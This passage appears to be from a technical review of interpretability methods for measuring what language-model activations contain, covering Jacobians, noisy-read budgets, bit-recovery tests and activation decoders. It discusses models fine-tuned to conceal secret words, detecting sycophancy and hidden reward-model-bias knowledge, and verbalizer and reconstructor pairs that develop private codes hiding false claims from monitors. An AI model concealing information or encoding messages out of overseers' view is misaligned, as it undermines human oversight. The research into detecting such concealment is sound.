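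Their averaging makes this especially likely. They use a Jacobian averaged over many texts and token positions, which they take from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). That paper averages across contexts to separate a model's general tendency to say a word from the word's role in one text. But averaging can hide a strong response when the goal is to measure survival. If a direction has a gain of 1 in half of all contexts and −1 in the other half, its average gain is 0. A decoder that can distinguish the two kinds of context could still recover a bit planted there. Shafran and Geva instead average squared effects, which cannot cancel.

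### Reading the stream through noise

Murphy's method adds noise to what each part of a network reads from the residual stream, to measure how precisely that part needs to read it. He adds the noise after LayerNorm has rescaled the stream's vector to a standard length, then rescales the vector again, so the network cannot overcome the noise by making its vectors longer. The noise enters only what that part reads, so the copy of a planted vector in the stream is unchanged.

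The amount of noise at a read limits how much information can pass through it. If U is the state of the stream and V is the noisy version that the layer receives, then

I(U; V) ≤ log(surface area of the sphere) − h(V | U),

where the sphere contains all vectors of the standard length and h(V | U) is the entropy that the noise contributes. More noise lowers the limit. GPT-2 Small has 25 reads, one before attention and one before the MLP in each of its 12 layers, and one before the output. Murphy fixes the sum of their limits as an information budget, and the network learns how to divide it while retraining adjusts all its weights.

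For both GPT-2 Small and a small vision transformer, performance stayed close to the original when the budget was above roughly 10,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and declined steadily below that. Dividing 10,000 nats evenly would give each read 400 nats, which in GPT-2 corresponds to a noise vector about three quarters as long as the state vector. The network still performs well because the noise is spread over 768 dimensions and so adds little along any one of them.

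The read before the output was the most protected in both models. The other reads received fairly equal shares, except near the beginning and end of the network. Attention usually received less than the MLP in the same layer. At 15,000 nats, GPT-2's two layer 1 reads and its layer 11 attention read had already fallen to the minimum, where the noise was about ten times as long as the state. A message planted before layer 1 would therefore have almost no influence on that layer's computation. Later layers could still read the message from the stream, so recovering it at the end of the network would not show that layer 1 had processed it.

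### Converting overlap into a recovery rate

Murphy measures the overlap between two states' noisy reads by the Bhattacharyya coefficient b, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that do not overlap. For one random bit, the accuracy of the best decoder must lie between

1 − b/2 and ½ + ½√(1 − b²).

If b is 0.6, for example, the best accuracy is between 70% and 90%, and for two Gaussian distributions with equal noise it would be 84%. A recovery test can therefore be compared directly with a noisy-reading measurement, as long as the decoder receives the same noisy read. A recovery rate above the upper limit would mean that the decoder was getting information by another route, and a rate below the lower limit would mean that it was missing information.

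In practice, the upper limit is safer. To reduce random variation, Murphy gives both inputs the same noise at earlier reads, which can make their overlap at the current read look smaller than it is. If b is too small, both limits rise. The upper limit is still valid, though less strict, but the lower one may be too high, which could lead an experimenter to wrongly blame the decoder. Murphy also approximates the noise distribution when calculating the overlap, so very small discrepancies would not be informative.

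Some of Murphy's results agree with independent evidence. He replaced one noun in each of 80 texts and measured how much of the difference reached the keys, the vectors that attention heads use to decide which tokens to read. Most heads kept about as much as a random projection would, but seven kept noticeably more. Earlier studies had linked six of these seven to induction, a process that continues patterns from earlier in a text. Two of the seven scored near zero on the usual test for induction, which measures only where heads attend, so the two measures capture different aspects of what a head does.

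Retraining limits what these measurements reveal about the original GPT-2. While training on about 2 billion tokens, the noisy network could have learned to increase the differences its predictions depend on and let others disappear. Its predictions can stay nearly the same while its internal geometry changes. Murphy leaves open when results from the retrained network apply to the original. Comparing the gains of the same directions before and after retraining would help show when they do.

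### A study on the same directions

No published study appears to have compared Jacobians, noisy reading and bit recovery on the same directions. Oskin's work comes closest, but it measures alignment instead of recovery. In his model, a direction written before the second layer kept about 10% of its alignment at the output, while one written in the last third of the model kept up to 80%. By the argument above, a trained decoder might recover a message equally well in both cases.

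The existing experiments also mostly concern different models. Patrawala and colleagues studied Jacobians in Llama, while Murphy studied noisy reading in GPT-2, where they found no cancellation. Pythia 160M, a small language model, would suit both methods. It uses LayerNorm, its developers released checkpoints from throughout training, and Dam and Gopalakrishnan found cancellation in it even though its MLPs have no gates. A study could proceed as follows:

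1. Compute a layer's Jacobian for many texts and select cancelled, untouched and reinforced directions, along with random ones. Check the linear approximation along each direction.
2. Plant one random bit at a time as a change of +a or −a, at the same small strength for every direction. Run each text without the bit as well, and subtract the undisturbed state.
3. Add a known amount of noise at the reading site, train a decoder for each direction, and convert its accuracy on new texts into a gain. Compare this with the gain that the Jacobian predicts, including the response perpendicular to the carrier.
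4. Retrain the network with noisy reads, calculate the overlap for the same pairs of states, and repeat the recovery test on those reads.
5. Repeat the first three steps with random weights.

The comparison should cover the sizes of the gains as well as their order, because a decoder that underestimates every gain by half would still rank the directions correctly. Strength must stay fixed because increasing it raises all three measures, which would make them correlate even if they disagreed about every direction.

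Disagreements would help locate the fault. If the recovered gains were too low only for cancelled directions, the decoder would probably be relying too much on the original carrier. If they were higher than the Jacobian predicts, the change might be too large for the linear approximation, or the message might be reaching the decoder by another route. If recovery matched the Jacobian in the original network and matched the overlap in the retrained one, but the gains differed between the two networks, retraining would have changed the geometry.

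## Decoders that describe activations in words

Researchers can also train a language model to describe another model's activations in text. Such a decoder can answer questions for which nobody has trained a probe. But a correct answer may come from what the decoder learned in training rather than from the activation. Researchers can tell which source an answer came from by planting information that the decoder could not have guessed.

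### How LatentQA trains a decoder

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a copy of Llama 3 8B to answer questions about the original model's activations. In a training example, they gave the original model an instruction, such as to imagine being a pirate, followed by an ordinary question, such as what colour the sky is. They inserted its activations from layer 15 into layer 0 of the copy, asked the copy how the assistant would speak, and trained it to answer "Like a pirate". Another language model wrote the dataset's 16,732 examples.

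The decoder could take a shortcut by reading the instruction's words from the activations at those words. In some examples, Pan and colleagues therefore supplied only the activations from the text after the instruction, where attention had carried traces of it. This resembles a planted-information test in which the instruction is the message and the later tokens are where it is read. In a test with hidden personas, the decoder received only the activations from the user's message and scored 10.8 points higher than GPT-4, which read the text of that message and the model's reply. The activations therefore seem to hold more information about the persona than the visible text does, although the comparison is also between two different models.

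### Natural language autoencoders

LatentQA needs questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) removes that requirement by pairing two language models. A verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token in its prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. A reconstructor reads only the explanation and outputs a vector ĥ. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training reduces the average of |h − ĥ|².

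Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of text snippets. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The verbalizer earns a higher reward when its explanation lets the reconstructor get closer to h. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same explanations, and a penalty helps keep the text readable. The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is calculated like R² and equals 1 for perfect reconstruction. FVE was about 0.3–0.4 after the first stage and 0.6–0.8 after the second.

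This objective does not require the explanations to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations were right about themes more often than about details. For a text on Korean history, one explanation mentioned a chronicle that was not in the text.

The researchers tested whether explanations relate to what the model does by editing them. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the explanation mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, reconstructed a vector from each version and added the difference to the model's state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another experiment, they edited an explanation to describe even numbers as penalized instead of rewarded, and the model chose odd numbers more often. These results show that the reconstructor can turn words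 into vectors that affect the model. They are weaker evidence that the verbalizer reads activations correctly, since a person could write the same sentences without looking at an activation.

### What the decoder already knows

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked a LatentQA decoder questions such as which currency a country uses. Its average accuracy was 0.64, the same as Llama 3.1 8B achieved when given the text and no activations. With Ministral 8B, the text alone gave higher accuracy, 0.68 against 0.61 for the decoder. Success on these questions is therefore not evidence that the decoder gets anything from the activations beyond the input text.

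Li and colleagues then planted facts that the decoder could not have learned in training. They invented people, each with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained a target model on their biographies. When each person's attributes matched the associations of their name, the decoder got the country right 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes between people and trained a new target model, the decoder was right 3% of the time. With entirely fictional names and attributes, it never gave a correct answer.

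In further experiments, they trained the decoder on fictional biographies. The table gives accuracy averaged over the six attributes, calculated from their results. Patchscopes is an older method that inserts an activation into a model with no training in reading activations. Its output counts as correct if the answer appears after insertion at any layer, which gives it many chances to guess.

| Models that had learned the facts | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes |
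|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target and decoder | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Decoder only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

In the bottom row, the target had never learned the facts, so its activations could not contain them. The decoders still did as well as when the target knew the facts. An experimenter who ran only the middle condition would have attributed the decoder's knowledge to the target.

The zeros in the top row do not prove that the facts were missing from the activations. The experimenters read only layers 1 to 15 of 32, and the model may retrieve such facts only in later layers. In the second condition, they trained a linear probe, which averaged 0.25. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing could explain much of that score, which makes it weak evidence that the facts were present.

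*Activation Oracles* (2025) reports better results from decoders trained on a wider range of tasks. These decoders recovered biographical facts that fine-tuning had put into a model and that did not appear in the input text. The failure of Li and colleagues' decoder therefore does not reflect a general limit of the approach.

### Reading the visible text back

Testing a decoder on a blank vector shows how often it can guess the answer without an activation, but does not rule out another shortcut. Activations contain much of the visible text, so a decoder can reconstruct that text and answer from it as any reader would. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion and attributes many of the decoders' apparent successes to it. Training encourages the shortcut, because one of the training tasks in Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* is to predict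 the text before or after an activation. Li and colleagues showed that the shortcut can work by training a model to turn activations back into text, giving only that text to Llama, and matching the LatentQA decoder on most types of question.

To test for text inversion, researchers must either compare the decoder with a reader that has the full text or change the activations while keeping the text the same. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods. One of its tests gives the decoder activations from the same tokens in different preceding contexts and checks whether the decoder's answers differ meaningfully. The paper's improved decoder did significantly better on this test than the original.

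For the other comparison, they asked why Qwen3 8B was about to revise its reasoning. The original decoder's answers scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it had only the last activation, and 2.10 when it had activations from the last 50 tokens. The second score was higher than Qwen3 8B's own score when it read the full text. This is some of the better evidence that such decoders can report more than the text reveals. However, Bauer and colleagues once trained a model on the same objective with the text instead of the activations, and it performed similarly to the decoder. They consider that result too uncertain to be strong evidence.

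In the same study, the original decoder usually answered "No" when asked whether a model was being sycophantic, and its accuracy was 50%. Yet the relative scores it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated sycophantic cases from the others with an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so chance is 0.5. The decoder's written answers therefore failed to convey information that the activations held.

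### Secret words

A word hidden in a model's weights makes a good planted message. Researchers fine-tune a model to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it, then ask a decoder for the word. Bauer and colleagues reported decoder accuracy of 46.6%. When they sampled ten answers and accepted one only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases had an accepted answer.

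The recovery rate depends heavily on which tokens the decoder reads and how it gives its answer. In *Activation Oracles*, decoders trained only on LatentQA-style data found the word 4.4% of the time from the whole sequence and 21.6% of the time from the single token that opens the assistant's turn. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that all four decoders they tested were more accurate when scoring a list of candidate words than when writing an answer freely.

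*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on models trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The verbalizers were trained on the original models, so their training contained no information about the fine-tuning. Their explanations contained the secret word at 14–27% of token positions. However, hints in the text might have been enough to suggest "moon". An experimenter could test this by running the same text through the model that hides "ship" and checking whether the explanations changed to "ship".

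A decoder's starting weights can also distort the result. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that a decoder built on top of a model with a secret word rarely recovers that word, and the decoder may have inherited the model's tendency not to write it. The paper therefore distinguishes what an activation represents from what a decoder can put into words.

Starting a decoder from the model under study can also make recovery too easy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The autoencoder's training text did not include these documents, but its explanations mentioned reward-model bias, and sometimes the Oxford study, even for generic prompts.

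However, the autoencoder started from the weights of the fine-tuned model, which already knew about the study. The mentions could therefore come from the verbalizer's own knowledge, as in Li and colleagues' decoder-only condition. The activations seem to have mattered too, since autoencoders trained to read a later layer did not mention reward-model bias. A more direct test would be to feed activations from the original Haiku 3.5 to the verbalizer. Any remaining mentions of the study would have to come from the verbalizer.

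### Swapped and edited explanations

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how much detail an explanation conveys, using the reconstructor to judge which of two explanations fits an activation better. For each of 40 conversations, he compared the activation's own explanation with explanations of activations from eight other conversations. The activation's own explanation fit better in all 320 comparisons. When he compared it with versions in which he had made one claim false, it fit better in only 60.2% of comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is barely distinguishable from chance. An explanation can thus identify a conversation without reliably conveying its details. But the test treats the original explanation as true, and errors in it would lower the second score.

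Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, got a similar result by changing 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in explanations of Qwen2.5 7B's activations. Reconstructions from the original explanations scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test missed claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%.

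Dingeto also planted facts by filling in template stories, so the correct content of every activation was known. Some facts could be decoded from the activations with 55–72% accuracy, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time. Dingeto calls this a readout gap, as opposed to a storage gap, where the activation does not contain the fact.

In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor also developed private codes. For example, a verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever a story contained a lamp, and the reconstructor would learn that "mirror" meant a lamp. When Dingeto used an independently trained reconstructor, the share of such false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. Good reconstruction can therefore show that the text carried information even when the text is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found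 little sign of such codes in their larger autoencoders, since paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French hardly lowered the FVE.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood compared explanations with probes on the same activations. He pressured two models to change their answers to survey questions. A simple classifier could identify a model's answer from the words of the explanation with an AUROC of up to 0.992, but its AUROC for detecting whether the pressure had changed that answer was at most 0.601. On one dataset, a probe on a single dimension of the activation detected this change with an AUROC of 0.765, compared with 0.577 for the explanations. The activations therefore contained at least some of the information missing from the explanations.

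Sood also ran what amounts to a bypass test on a language model that judged the explanations. He added an unusual word to every explanation from one group and to none from the other, and the judge did not detect the word. A language model that grades a decoder's text acts as a second decoder, so its errors also lower the recovery rate.

### Subtracting the score of a blank vector

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embedding Benchmark*, measured how much a decoder can recover from an embedding, a single vector that summarises an input. The inputs are images, some of which contain text, such as photographs of signs and scanned documents. A small language model receives the embedding and a question about the image, and has to answer without seeing the image itself. The benchmark, from August 2026, includes these results for an embedding model called Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B:

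| What the decoder received with the question | Score |
|---|---|
| The image's own embedding | 32.92 |
| Another image's embedding | 21.13 |
| A vector of zeros | 20.25 |
| No embedding, in training or testing | 21.96 |

The embedding raises the score by 32.92 − 20.25 = 12.67 points. The other 20.25 points, over 60% of the total, are available from the question alone. To estimate how many answers the decoder reads from the embedding, suppose that it can read a share r of them and guesses the rest as well as it does with a blank vector. Then

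0.3292 = r + (1 − r) × 0.2025,

which gives r = 0.16. This assumes that the answers it can read are no easier to guess than the others.

A vector of zeros is unlike any of the decoder's training inputs, so it may make the decoder guess badly. The decoder trained without embeddings is a fairer baseline because it learned to guess from questions alone. Measured against it, the gain falls to 10.96 points.

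The next table shows how well embeddings from Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, the largest embedding model tested, preserve text. In the middle column, the embedding model received the question when it made the embedding. The last column is for a different model that received the image.

| Type of question | Embedding of the image | Embedding of image and question | Original image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 62.67 | 81.67 | 81.67 |
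| Text in photographs | 23.07 | 59.37 | 85.60 |
| Documents and charts | 13.88 | 55.64 | 85.63 |

Very little of the text can be recovered from an embedding made without access to the question. The higher scores in the middle column do not necessarily mean that the embedding retains more of the text, because the embedding model could have computed the answer and stored only that.

Li, Yang and colleagues' conclusion that natural images survive better than text is less certain, because the questions about natural images may just be easier to guess. For the 2B model, the blank scores in the three equally large categories must add up to 60.75. If nearly all of that came from natural images, where the full score was 61.67, the embedding would have added only about one point there. Blank scores for each category would settle this.

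The decoder also accounts for some of the loss. On the development questions, replacing it with a larger one raised the 2B model's score from 34.80 to about 37.

### Evenly spread embeddings with unreadable content

Some training methods encourage embeddings to be isotropic, or evenly spread in all directions. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (Santoso, Fadil and colleagues, October 2026) proved that isotropic embeddings do not necessarily contain anything useful. Suppose that each input consists of a sentence C and an unrelated vector U of independent Gaussian numbers. An encoder that ignores C and outputs U produces perfectly isotropic embeddings. It also gives identical embeddings to two corrupted copies of an input that share U, as many training methods require. But the embeddings contain no information about the sentence.

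The researchers also trained encoders on corrupted text. One learned to match its own representation of the clean text, while another learned representations from which a decoder could predict the clean text's characters. Averaged over positions in the text, their representations had almost the same effective rank, 15.76 and 15.82. When the researchers used a corrupted text to search for its clean version among 40,000, the first encoder succeeded 13.5% of the time and the second 98.8%.

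The experiment shows that two sets of averaged vectors can have the same effective rank but very different recoverable content. Even when the search used only the averaged vectors, the success rates were 6.15% and 94.45%. These encoders do not demonstrate the theorem directly, because vectors with an effective rank of 16 in a 512-dimensional space are far from isotropic. The effective ranks also differed, at 15.76 and 33.04, when the researchers computed them from individual positions.

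Santoso and colleagues divide a decoder's average surprise at the correct text into three parts: the uncertainty the corrupted input leaves, the information the encoder loses, and the decoder's own error. In a more controlled experiment, the corruption was reversible, so the first part was zero. Even so, encoders trained only to match representations found the right text less than 1% of the time, while those trained to predict characters found it over 99.9% of the time.

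The low scores could come from lost information or from the search method. For clean text, the search method caused the low score in at least one encoder. All of that encoder's representations shared a large common component, which made them look alike. Subtracting their average raised the success rate from 0.76% to 100%. For corrupted text, the same correction raised it only from 0.75% to 1.58%, so the cause of that failure remains unclear.

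### Why free text reveals less about directions

Recovering a planted bit is evidence about the direction it was planted along, because the two possible messages differ only in the sign of the change along that direction. A decoder's written answer, however, may depend on any part of the activation vector. If a decoder always names the correct word out of 1,000 equally likely ones, it has recovered about 10 bits, but those bits could lie along ten directions or be spread over thousands. If an experimenter planted ten bits along ten chosen directions, they could measure a separate recovery rate for each direction.

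Reconstructing the activation from the text does not solve this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale activations to length 1, so the explanations do not need to convey the activations' original length. Like R², the FVE can stay high when a weak planted message is lost, because a vector a tenth as long as the activation has only 1% of its squared length. They acknowledge that they cannot tell which part of an activation led to an explanation, and that their method does not currently give insight into the geometry of representations.

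A bit-recovery test can still use a decoder that answers in words. The experimenter could add a concept vector or its opposite to the same state, have the decoder score two fixed answers, and repeat the test with blank and swapped vectors. This would work best for directions that correspond to a familiar concept. A random direction may have no name, so a decoder could fail to describe it even if the model preserved it perfectly.
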